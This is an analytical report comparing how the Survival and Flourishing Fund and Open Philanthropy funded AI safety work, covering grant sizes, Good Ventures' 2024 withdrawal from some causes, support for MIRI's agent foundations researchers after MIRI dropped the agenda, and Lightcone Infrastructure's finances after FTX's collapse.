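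He expected new donors to fill the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. For Lightcone, most of the new money came from Moskovitz, through SFF's 2026 Main Round. Moskovitz's arrival as a Funder makes 2025 the last good year for comparing SFF's grantees with Open Philanthropy's.

### Grant size and length

McAleese puts Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant at about $257,000 and SFF's at $100,000. The averages are much further apart, at $1.67 million and $274,000, because a few very large grants raise Open Philanthropy's average. These figures cover several years. By 2025, the median recommendation on SFF's whole list had risen to $240,000, close to Open Philanthropy's earlier median.

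Coefficient Giving's public AI grants in 2025 were still much larger on average than SFF's, at $1.8 million compared with $390,000. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 226 such grants from Coefficient Giving, totaling about $400 million, and 89 from SFF, totaling $35 million.

Open Philanthropy also made many small grants. It gave $22,450 to AI Safety Hungary and reported giving $42,807 for a cybersecurity bootcamp. Todd thought it could easily overlook new organizations that needed less than $250,000. About half of its AI grants were that size or smaller, so the difficulty was in finding these organizations.

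The funders also differed in how long their grants were meant to last. Six of the fifteen shared recipients had an Open Philanthropy grant covering two or three years. SFF's lists don't give a term, and its grantees generally had to apply again in the next round. SFF recommended grants to 18 of the 27 large recipients in both 2024 and 2025, but the amounts could change sharply. Its recommendation for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience fell from $1,083,000 in 2024 to $565,000 in 2025, during the first half of the Centre's three-year grant from Open Philanthropy.

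## Why did the two funders choose differently?

Beliefs about AI explain part of the difference. Tallinn favors strict limits on AI development, while Open Philanthropy paid mostly for research and training. But Good Ventures also stopped paying for certain kinds of work in 2024, regardless of what Open Philanthropy's staff thought of it, and the S-process let a few recommenders support theorists whom the staff rated less highly. Each funder also left some work to other donors, though they don't seem to have agreed on who would fund what.

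### What Tallinn wants

Tallinn began worrying about AI in 2009, when he read essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and found them convincing at once. He explains in *I invest in AI. It's the biggest risk to humanity* that he kept investing in AI companies to have a voice of concern on the inside, but he found this frustrating. When Google bought DeepMind, he took part in the discussions that led to a promised ethics board at the company, but the plan failed.

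Tallinn's guidance for the 2026 round separates restrictive from constructive efforts, according to Shapira. The restrictive ones include certifying large data centers, setting speed limits on training runs, and making developers liable for harm. Tallinn also wants labels showing whether people are dealing with a human or a machine, committees that can veto large deployments, and global off switches.

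The constructive efforts allow for the possibility that powerful AI will arrive anyway. They include tools to help groups think better together, AI for health, and hardware that can shut itself down or report how people use it. Another is guaranteed safe AI, which would have to meet quantitative safety standards that people can read and check. Tallinn also lists "protective moralities", ideas that might lead an uncontrollable AI to treat people well.

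In December 2026 he went further and called for a moratorium on developing the most advanced models, according to International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026). Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'* quotes him telling the BBC that, unless governments act, "I expect human extinction in the next few years." He would let people keep using existing models until the world is ready to take the next steps more carefully, according to *Jaan Tallinn* by ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster.

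The interview came after the 2026 Main Round, so it can't explain those grants. But Tallinn had already backed PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt of this kind.

### What Coefficient Giving wants

Coefficient Giving's AI fund supports technical safety research, governance and policy, and the training of people for both, according to My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*. Its recent open calls vary widely. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) describes one from March 2026 for bringing new talent into the field. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes another that offered $10–30 million for work on how global health and poorer countries should prepare for a world transformed by AI.

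Its governance call is the easiest to compare with Tallinn's list. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* names six subjects:

- technical tools for governance, such as ways to oversee the computing power that AI uses
- detailed government policy proposals
- safety policies for the leading AI companies
- international agreements
- law, including liability
- analysis of how AI might develop and cause a catastrophe

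Much of this overlaps with what Tallinn wants. Someone working on liability law or on hardware that enforces limits could reasonably have applied to either funder. But the call includes no position on a moratorium, and it mostly covers developing and testing ideas rather than campaigning for them.

In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that the staff were very uncertain about how large the risk was, which dangers mattered most, and what would reduce them. He said this was why most of the AI money had gone to developing talent and producing basic knowledge. His team spent almost no time advocating particular policies, and its grantees sometimes pushed for opposite ones.

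He thought the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks and that governments needed to regulate them substantially. He and Tallinn disagree mainly about how confidently anyone can say what should be done.

This explanation fits Open Philanthropy's grants for university research, benchmarks and MATS, and SFF's support for MIRI's campaign. It fits some other funding less well. Open Philanthropy funded Palisade Research, whose demonstrations are meant to alarm policymakers, and Moskovitz helped fund PauseAI Global in 2026. SFF gave more of its 2025 AI money to policy research than to advocacy.

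### Recommenders and permanent staff

Agent foundations isn't on Tallinn's list, at least as Shapira describes it. SFF's support for theory in 2025 came mostly from the three Freedom Track recommenders. One of them, Mowshowitz, says he still values agent foundations and other research outside the mainstream. The recommenders' own beliefs mattered here, and the S-process let them act on those beliefs without persuading a majority.

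The recommenders have a lot of room to depart from Tallinn's views. In 2021, their goal was long-term survival and flourishing as the funders would understand it, which Mowshowitz called open to interpretation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says the Speculators who screen applications also weigh Tallinn's priorities together with their own reasons. The Speculators include Yudkowsky, Soares, Critch and Habryka, so people close to MIRI and LessWrong help decide which applications get into the round.

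Tallinn still has a strong indirect influence because he chooses the recommenders. Shapira says that Speculators and recommenders who find great projects get larger budgets in later rounds. This gives them a reason to look for promising work that others have missed, as long as the people judging the results eventually agree that it was promising.

According to Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's staff didn't decide by majority vote either, and they often disagreed about which grants were good enough. But each grant had to pass an internal review, and then a donor had to accept the recommendation, so a program officer who loved an unusual project could not fund it alone.

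The staff also stated preferences that would count against many SFF grantees. In the governance call, they set a higher standard for general support than for specific projects, usually favored researchers at think tanks or academic labs over independent ones, and discouraged proposals for new organizations with several broad aims. SFF gives general support by default, and its recommenders can back a single theorist who has a fiscal sponsor. These differences probably explain some of SFF's relatively large support for independent researchers, although the governance call didn't cover technical alignment research.

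Habryka doubts that permanent grantmakers have any advantage. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he argues that grantmaking doesn't benefit from specialization because people who do it full time lose direct experience of the work they fund. He thinks Open Philanthropy did better when its staff were also researchers who published their reasoning. But someone who follows a field for years can notice which organizations deliver results.

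The S-process doesn't by itself favor unusual work, as the 2021 round shows. Mowshowitz thought the effective altruism ecosystem had largely captured that round. Most of his colleagues used the movement's ways of thinking, whether or not they identified with it. He and one other recommender, who shared many of his doubts about the movement, changed some grants but failed to get their main points across to the others.

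He also noticed that the group accepted certain kinds of impact, such as writing AI policy papers or gaining influence, without asking what they would lead to. The same procedure produced a much less conventional list in 2025, after Tallinn chose different people and the field grew. SFF's structure can give an unusual opinion more weight, but only if someone in the round holds it.

### The 2024 withdrawal

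In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, stop expanding into new causes in the near term. These sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures funded $575 million of Open Philanthropy's recommendations in 2023, so at that level the cut would be under $29 million a year across all causes, including animal welfare.

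The announcement gave lack of time as the reason. Good Ventures had added new areas quickly, and its leaders could not give them all enough attention. It wanted to concentrate on work its leaders felt more "bought in" on. Good Ventures made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and it said the cuts didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

Good Ventures didn't list the sub-causes. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave one example. He said his staff had hoped to explore a new area, whether digital minds could be moral patients (beings whose interests matter for their own sake), but Good Ventures would not fund it. Grantees and outsiders had to infer the rest.

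| Area | How it became public | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger named it | Good Ventures open to it again by October 2025 |
| Farmed invertebrates and wild animals | A grantee, Rethink Priorities, reported it | Another donor committed to its insect work through 2026 |
| Rationality community building | Lightcone reported it | Not mentioned in the October 2025 update |
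| Some right-of-center AI policy advocacy | Critics alleged a broad ban, and Muehlhauser confirmed a narrower limit | Good Ventures open to a wider range by October 2025 |
| Macrostrategy and futurism (research on humanity's long-term prospects) | Berger mentioned it in the October 2025 update | Good Ventures considers proposals case by case |
| Gene editing | One commenter listed it without giving a source | Unknown |

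The rationality case is the best documented. According to Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Lightcone told its supporters that Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for a group doing almost any rationality community building, even if that was a small part of the group's work and there was a strong case for the rest. Lightcone's 2024 appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, says its past funders' reasons were mostly unrelated to cost-effectiveness.

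Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly right of center. In the discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, one person called a similar claim false without giving evidence, which annoyed Habryka. Others pointed to grants for a conservative-leaning Norwegian think tank, the Niskanen Center's immigration work, and a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. The last of these dates from 2021, and none was for AI policy, so they don't settle what Good Ventures would fund in AI after 2024.

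Muehlhauser later confirmed that Good Ventures would not fund some kinds of right-of-center AI advocacy, though the boundaries were fuzzy. He said other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such work, and that good proposals were harder to find than money. Habryka thought Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do this work.

### Why Good Ventures narrowed its giving

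Moskovitz discussed his reasons at length in the comments under Berger's post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He has since deleted his account, so his comments appear as anonymous, according to a podcast description preserved by Longterm Wiki. The replies make it fairly clear which comments are his.

He said his energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were all scarcer than his money. Every unusual grant was another decision he might have to explain or defend, and he wanted to save that effort for AI safety. He had cut funding in the areas he believed in least and that had the most potential for trouble. For example, he could imagine someone persuading him about insects, but after long thought he still preferred to help chickens, cows and pigs.

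Reputation was part of the reason. Moskovitz worried that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious robots turning on humanity. He also didn't want to find he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. But he objected when people reduced his concerns to public relations, because he also felt personally responsible for how others used his money.

Moskovitz had once proposed giving the money to an independent organization to redistribute, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. As an example, he said that many people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney, though his only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed the man. Tallinn faces a similar risk when SFF's recommenders choose something embarrassing, so his willingness to fund odd projects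 must come partly from his tolerance for that risk.

Habryka thought "withdrawing from sub-causes" was a misleading description because, in his view, Good Ventures had blacklisted people for their associations and conclusions, even when they were working toward goals it shared. He also argued that unusual ideas had attracted donors like Tallinn and McCaleb, so abandoning those ideas could reduce the total money available. Another commenter pointed out that most of the recent bad press about effective altruism concerned areas that Good Ventures was keeping.

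Moskovitz partly accepted the first criticism. He had tried to make narrower cuts but found that his first impression of a grant didn't predict the outcomes that bothered him, so he needed broader rules. He also said he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to leave the decisions to its staff.

So a missing grant after 2024 doesn't necessarily show what Open Philanthropy's staff believed. Berger said Good Ventures had not deferred to them on the costs and benefits, and he agreed that they would lose a nontrivial share of their most valuable grants. At least one commenter suspected that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders also wanted to drop these areas, but offered only secondhand evidence.

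Tallinn has a different constraint, which is that much of his wealth is in startup shares he can't easily sell. In *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, he calls this a big limit on his philanthropy and admits that investing first and giving later works badly if very powerful AI is coming soon. Having his wealth tied up in shares limits how much SFF can give, but it doesn't rule out particular kinds of work.

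### Leaving work to other funders

Both funders say they want grantees to have more sources of money. Berger called the field's dependence on one donor a structural risk, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund says its Matching Pledges are meant to diversify funding. Neither appears to have published a cap on its share of a grantee's budget.

Open Philanthropy sometimes deliberately left work to other funders. Muehlhauser said it often declined a good proposal because another funder was a better fit. Some policy groups outside the United States are better off with local donors, and others want to avoid Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies. His side of the organization had directed tens of millions of dollars from other donors in a year, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had dropped.

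There was also a rough division by grant size. Coefficient Giving says other funders should ideally handle governance projects that need less than $200,000 a year, though it would consider those they had rejected. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an argument for supporting the Long-Term Future Fund, says Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to run from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars into the millions. Open Philanthropy also made many small grants.

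The clearest explanation on SFF's side comes from Mowshowitz, a recommender who gave low priority to talent development in 2025, partly because he expected others to pay for it. This fits the huge gap between the two funders' support for MATS. But his own track strongly backed PIBBSS, which also brings new people into the field. Other recommenders may have made that choice, or Mowshowitz may have valued the research itself.

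He also rejects the idea that a donor should pay only when nobody else will. He argues that under this rule an organization can raise more by putting its best work at risk than by protecting its core activities. A recommender who follows his advice will sometimes fund groups that Good Ventures would have supported anyway, which was one of Zach's worries about the 2026 round.

SFF's own history is evidence against a planned division. Habryka says Open Philanthropy declined to fund his work on SFF and Lightspeed and several times discouraged him from doing it. One commenter thought the refusal made sense, because Tallinn already wanted to give and Open Philanthropy's money would not have made him more independent. Habryka replied that he had wanted money for development and operations, to build something that would attract more donors. Moskovitz said he was sorry if the staff had discouraged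 Habryka, and that he too had hoped for a diversity of funders.

The two funders nevertheless had informal links through their shared grantees and through people like Todd, an SFF recommender who knew a lot about what Good Ventures would fund. These links could have helped recommenders find funding gaps, or given both funders the same opinions.

### The six organizations without continuing support

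These explanations can be checked against the six large SFF grantees that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding or had not funded recently. The amounts are SFF's recommendations for 2024 and 2025 combined.

| Organization | SFF | Most likely explanation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS Action Fund | $2.4 million | Unknown | No known application to Open Philanthropy |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1.8 million | Good Ventures' limits | Strong |
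| MIRI | $1.7 million | Good Ventures' limits and different beliefs | Moderate |
| Center for AI Safety | $1.4 million | Unknown | The exit grant has a date but no public reason |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $1.3 million | Good Ventures' limits | Moderate |
| METR | $0.7 million | METR's own choice | One secondhand account |

Good Ventures' limits on what it funds probably explain why the two funders differed on Lightcone and the Foundation for American Innovation, whose exit grant dates from July 2024. Together, these two groups received $3.1 million from SFF, a third of what it gave the six. Adding MIRI brings the share to about half, but the difference over MIRI is hard to attribute to one cause. Its ties to the rationality community, its theoretical work and its campaign for strict limits on AI could each have counted against it.

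The 2024 withdrawal doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy stopped funding the Center for AI Safety, which received its exit grant in October 2023. Open Philanthropy may have applied similar limits before Good Ventures announced them, or its staff may have had some other objection.

METR's funding may not reflect either funder's judgment. Habryka says METR mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest, and that relying on other donors instead used up a large share of what they could give.

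## Did the fund sustain theoretical alignment research?

Agent foundations is the most likely example of a research agenda that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) sustained after others gave it up. Open Philanthropy had doubts about the research from the start, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which named the agenda, let its agent foundations team go in 2024. SFF recommended about $1.7 million for theorists the following year. But SFF seems to have done little for MIRI when Open Philanthropy's grants ended, and MIRI was mostly doing other work by the time SFF made it a large grant.

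### Open Philanthropy's review

Supporters of agent foundations research argue that nobody has a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. Without one, people who build a very powerful system will probably make mistakes, and supporters think even small mistakes could be disastrous.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy put an unusual amount of effort into assessing whether MIRI was making progress. MIRI chose five recent results, four on logical uncertainty and one on how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself. Four technical advisors and eight outside academics reviewed the papers. The advisors included Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and how it could make advanced AI safer.

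The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. The advisors thought the five results together amounted to roughly what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if people developed transformative AI within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's language models.

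Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, partly because it was unsure of its assessment and wanted some people in the field to study how standard approaches could go wrong. It also credited MIRI with explaining the problem of giving AI the right values long before most people paid attention to it. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

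MIRI had predicted that, whether or not its research was going well, the reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had much longer conversations with its researchers. This makes the bad reviews weaker evidence than they seem. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, still called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts responded to the papers.

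Open Philanthropy's next grant was much larger, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The increase was mainly due to a new review by a respected machine-learning researcher, who was very positive about logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical of the research overall, but now thought it had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

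| Year | Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | not stated |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | three years |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | two years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | two years |

These four grants total $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy also gave $150,000 for a program to retrain people for AI safety work.

The growth doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy had become convinced of the research's value. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) says that its view of the pros and cons had barely changed, and that a committee had set the amount by pooling its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for the 2020 grant.

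### Who paid when the grants stopped

MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover about 60% of its budget in 2020 and 2021. The last grant should have run out around the start of 2022, and there is no known renewal.

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a reason for not renewing MIRI's grant. Todd's account of Good Ventures leaving the rationality community includes MIRI, but Good Ventures announced its limits in 2024, too late to explain why a grant that ended two years earlier wasn't renewed. MIRI may have had less need for a renewal. MIRI (2024) says it began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and other donors had just given it a lot of money.

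The largest gift came from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), MIRI sold the donated tokens for $15.6 million, more than all four of Open Philanthropy's general support grants combined. The donor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million of it each year from 2021 to 2024, and the rest from 2025. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year then, so the gift could cover between a third and almost half of each year's spending. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million.

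Tallinn's known contributions around that time were much smaller. BERI, which distributed his donations before SFF took over, gave MIRI $300,000 in 2020, half of what MIRI had expected and about 4% of a year's budget. SFF or Tallinn may have given more in other years, but no single gift before May 2021 can have been very large, because MIRI ranked Buterin's as the third-largest contribution to its research program. SFF's 2024 recommendation was also tiny.

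SFF's 2025 grant, by contrast, provided $1.6 million in matching money, about 23% of the $7.1 million that MIRI expected to spend that year and well above the 10% minimum for a material share. The grant helped MIRI grow, but MIRI did not need it to stay open, because it would have had $10 million in reserves at the end of 2025 without raising anything. MIRI wanted the extra money because it aims to keep two years of spending in reserve and planned to hire.

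Early in 2026 Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave MIRI $10 million, about six times as much as SFF had given. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Moskovitz was once again one of MIRI's largest donors, so he had not permanently left its support to Tallinn.

### MIRI gives up on its own agenda

Neither man's recent funding of MIRI is good evidence that he supports theory. MIRI began moving into policy and public communication in 2023, and the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called this work MIRI's new top priority. MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

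That June, MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team, but AI was advancing so quickly that they no longer expected its work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI considered making the team a separately funded group with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor, then decided on a full separation.

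Some commenters on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) were surprised. One pointed out that pausing AI development is only useful if people use the extra time, so an organization campaigning for a pause should want this research to continue. Someone from MIRI's side replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and was glad that agent foundations existed, but its leaders didn't have enough hope in the agenda to support it themselves. Another commenter thought the split could help the theorists raise money from people who disagree with MIRI's politics.

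MIRI's 2026 budget shows how much it has changed. It planned to spend roughly $8 million: $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations and $2.3 million on research. The research figure includes most of its governance work, and MIRI describes its remaining in-house alignment research as a small amount. If MIRI divided SFF's 2025 grant in the same proportions, about $460,000 would go to research of all kinds, and only a fraction of that to theory.

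The clearest withdrawal from the agenda was MIRI's, at the end of June 2024. Open Philanthropy was an unlikely replacement because, according to Todd, it considered most agent foundations work below its funding bar.

### The 2025 theory grants

About a month after the split, one member of the team published *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. The author had no job or funding and had set up an account on Patreon, a site where supporters fund someone's work through monthly payments. The author planned to keep studying "tiling agents", which means working out when a self-modifying AI will preserve the properties that make it safe. A reader noted that a salary would require hundreds of supporters at the highest payment level then available.

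SFF gave theoretical alignment research little support at first. Its grant list for the second half of 2024 includes only one of 2025's core agent foundations recipients, the Eisenstat program, at $103,000. Other theorists, such as James Payor, may still have had money from Lightspeed's 2023 grants.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.67 million for work in or close to agent foundations:

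- **Sam Eisenstat ($593,000)** is developing a mathematical theory of how minds organize information into concepts.
- **John Wentworth ($258,000) and David Lorell ($230,000)** study whether different minds that learn about the same world will form concepts that translate into one another. If they do, people might be able to find human concepts inside an AI and direct it toward them.
- **James Payor ($202,000)** works on the logic of self-reference, including how programs that can read each other's code could prove that it is safe to cooperate.
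- **The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, or CORAL ($140,000)**, is Vanessa Kosoy's group. It extends the mathematics of learning to agents whose surroundings are too complicated for them to model completely.
- **The Agent Foundations Field Network, or AFFINE ($165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design)**, supports researchers in the field, including some who used to work at MIRI.

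The total depends on how broadly one defines theory. The Topos Institute applies category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, to practical problems. Live Theory and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute are also conceptual, but further from the original agenda. Three others are borderline: PIBBSS mostly trains people, Alignment of Complex Systems does some experiments, and Timaeus studies how existing neural networks learn.

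| What counts as theory | 2025 total | Share of the round | Depended on outside donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipients in the list above | $1.67 million | 4.9% | $0 |
| Adding Topos, Live Theory and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $2.10 million | 6.1% | $0.09 million |
| Adding PIBBSS, Alignment of Complex Systems and Timaeus | $4.10 million | 11.9% | $1.60 million |

The narrowest total is the best one for judging whether SFF sustained agent foundations. None of it depended on matching donations, and SFF had awarded about $630,000 of it early as Speculation Grants. By contrast, three-quarters of the money for the borderline groups was conditional. (The $2.7 million theory category used earlier includes Topos, Live Theory and Alignment of Complex Systems, but not the other additions.)

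The core theorists also had wider support than the whole category. The Freedom Track provided 41% of their money, the same as its share of the round, and all their grants included money from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. Alignment of Complex Systems and PIBBSS relied much more on a few enthusiasts. Soares and Bourgon probably knew this research well from their time at MIRI, so the theorists may have had better-informed supporters than usual on the Main Track that year.

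### A field or a few salaries?

The grants to Wentworth, Lorell and Payor averaged $230,000. If supporting one researcher for a year costs about that much, $1.67 million would pay for about seven. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million a year in 2020 and 2021, more than two and a half times as much, although MIRI spent some of it on other work. SFF kept some theorists employed but did not restore the funding that MIRI once had.

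SFF's money was probably a large share of those theorists' income. They don't publish budgets, but a grant of more than $200,000 for work led by one person is unlikely to be a minor supplement. It is still unclear whether someone else would have paid for the work.

The Long-Term Future Fund was the most natural alternative because it often supports individuals. It gave MIRI $100,000 in 2020. But it wasn't fully independent of Tallinn, who had given it $675,000 through SFF, according to the report *July 2021* by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. The 18 grants in that report averaged about $55,000. If later grants were similar in size, the fund could have kept some theorists working part-time or on low pay, but would have struggled to replace all of SFF's support.

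Some money came from elsewhere. At least one person quickly signed up to pay the former MIRI researcher $500 a month on Patreon. AFFINE sought at least $179,520 through Manifund for a one-month seminar for people new to the field (*One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*). These sources could support a person for a while or pay for an event, but there is no sign that they could have replaced $1.67 million a year.

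SFF probably sustained part of the agenda in 2025. Some of the researchers would surely have continued without it, since mathematicians can work on little money and several were committed to these problems whatever funders thought. Others might have taken jobs at universities or AI companies and had less time for the research.

SFF did much less to give the field a stable home. One participant in the newsletter discussion said that AFFINE had applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but had received relatively little. As a result, people still expected to apply for money separately. AFFINE's two 2025 recommendations total $244,000, about enough for one researcher at the rate above. Researchers on one-year grants can keep writing papers, but they can't easily train students or commit to a project that might take five years.

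There had been good reasons to want a separate organization. One person who helped the team look for a new sponsor had first drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision. After talking with the researchers, this person concluded that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agendas than staying at an organization with little hope for their work. Others thought forcing everyone to agree on one agenda would be a mistake, and preferred an umbrella organization for individual researchers.

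### What happened next

Theoretical alignment research continued. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published conditions under which two minds that make the same predictions can translate their concepts into each other's terms. Eisenstat developed a related theory of concepts called condensation. This work addresses the old question of whether people and AI systems could mean the same things by their concepts, but it doesn't yet provide a method for making an AI safe.

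AFFINE tried to recruit people to the field by offering 30 free places at its seminar near Prague, scheduled for April 28 to May 28, 2026. Kumar, whose paper had impressed a reviewer ten years earlier, was among the mentors. The organizers had planned to start on March 13 and warned that slow funding might delay the seminar until May. At the minimum budget, it cost about $6,000 per participant.

They also hoped to turn it into a year-long fellowship for about ten of the most promising people, if they could raise more money. In Manifund's *AFFINE Event-Prep*, the team was still approaching mentors for another seminar or fellowship and improving its pitch to funders. Manifund records a $10,000 donation toward this. The long-term plan is to build a hub and start several research organizations, which would require far more money than AFFINE has received so far.

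SFF's support continued in the 2026 Main Round. It recommended the Eisenstat program again and more than doubled its recommendation for Alignment of Complex Systems. Moskovitz supplied part of the money for Alignment of Complex Systems, so SFF's process was now directing some of his money to theoretical work that Open Philanthropy might once have rejected. But Alignment of Complex Systems is only a borderline case, so its larger recommendation doesn't show that funding for agent foundations grew.

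### Did the agenda deserve to shrink?

Open Philanthropy's advisors and MIRI's leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, were both pessimistic about agent foundations, but for different reasons. The advisors mostly doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial to making AI safe. Soares and Yudkowsky had believed in the agenda enough to create a team, but gave up on it because they thought time was running out.

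Events since 2016 have strengthened both objections. AI has advanced very quickly through deep learning, the situation where the advisors thought the research would help least. A theory of ideal reasoning may explain little about a neural network that nobody designed step by step. If powerful AI is only a few years away, research that might take decades also looks like a poor use of money.

Supporters reply to the second objection that theorists will have the time they need if governments halt AI development. Even without a halt, AI systems may become able to speed up research before the most dangerous systems arrive, and one participant in the newsletter discussion wanted the field to be ready for that. Either opportunity would be much harder to use if the few people who understood the problems had already moved on, which is a reason to keep a small group working even if its current approach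 is too slow.

*AFFINE a retrospective* also argues that funders are biased against theoretical alignment research. It says that status and funding go to work whose value is easy to see, and that most training programs expect results within months. In an unsettled field, the easiest way to produce results that quickly is to accept somebody else's framework and solve a manageable problem inside it. The retrospective suggests that this draws newcomers away from foundational questions.

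This bias seems real, but it doesn't show that the neglected work is valuable. One could use the same argument to defend a field that would never produce anything useful. Open Philanthropy also did not reject agent foundations out of impatience, since it paid experts to read the papers and one of its staff spent weeks on the agenda.

MIRI's slow progress may also be partly due to its secrecy. The researcher who turned to Patreon had found the secrecy exhausting and thought it slowed the research considerably by depriving people of feedback. Something was supposed to happen if MIRI discovered something good enough, but it was never clear what. The researcher planned to discuss more in public and publish more, so work done that way could go better than MIRI's record suggests.

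The best argument for SFF's grants is that agent foundations has some chance of proving extremely valuable, even if it isn't the most promising agenda. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI millions of dollars because it saw that chance in an unusual approach, though it doubted most of MIRI's research. SFF made a similar bet with less money, about 5% of its 2025 round. It could easily lose that bet, but it would lose only a few researchers' salaries. If those researchers left the field for lack of funding and the skeptics turned out to be mistaken, training replacements would take years.

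## Did it sustain other work that Open Philanthropy dropped or declined?

Lightcone Infrastructure is the clearest case of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) helping to keep an organization going after Open Philanthropy stopped funding it, although individual donors helped more. SFF funded AI Safety Camp, a training program, after another fund had turned it down, but SFF had also turned it down. Groups that campaign for strict limits on AI mostly used SFF's money to grow, not to replace lost funding. There is too little evidence to judge whether SFF sustained the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how AI could lead to extreme suffering.

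### Lightcone after Open Philanthropy

Lightcone runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Lightcone's three biggest funders used to be Open Philanthropy, SFF and the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* records $4.5 million from Open Philanthropy in September 2022, meant to last two years, though the wiki marks the entry as failing its source check.

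Open Philanthropy then stopped funding Lightcone in two steps. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes another $2.96 million over two years. Most of it was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, but $370,000 was an exit grant for everything else Lightcone did. Good Ventures' withdrawal from certain causes in 2024 ended the remaining support. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of the grants at Open Philanthropy, said the withdrawal came before staff had decided whether to continue funding Lightcone, and he wasn't sure what they would have chosen.

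FTX's collapse did as much damage. Lightcone gave back about half of what it had received from the Future Fund and spent another 15% of it on lawyers. It shrank from about $8 million a year to $3 million. Lightcone says Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb kept it going in 2023 with $1 million each. When it appealed for funds in late 2024, it had about $200,000 in the bank and needed $3 million for the next twelve months, but it raised just over $2 million.

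Tallinn's help is hard to measure because some of it was an advance on future grants. He and the corporation that runs SFF provided $1.7 million toward Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate. In return, Lightcone expected him to pay only half of any future SFF recommendation until he had withheld a total of $1.29 million. SFF's Initiative Committee listed $1.92 million for Lightcone in 2024, and the settlement may account for most of it. If so, most of that money went to FTX's creditors rather than to Lightcone's work, but Lightcone had only $200,000 in the bank and could hardly have raised the money elsewhere.

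The arrangement also makes SFF's 2025 recommendation of $1,311,000 look larger than it was. Of that, $811,000 had no matching condition, and half of $811,000 is about $406,000. Lightcone Infrastructure used $3.1 million in donations in 2025:

| What the donations paid for in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's costs beyond its own revenue | $0.4 million |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
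| Interest on Lighthaven's mortgage, deferred from 2024 | $1.0 million |

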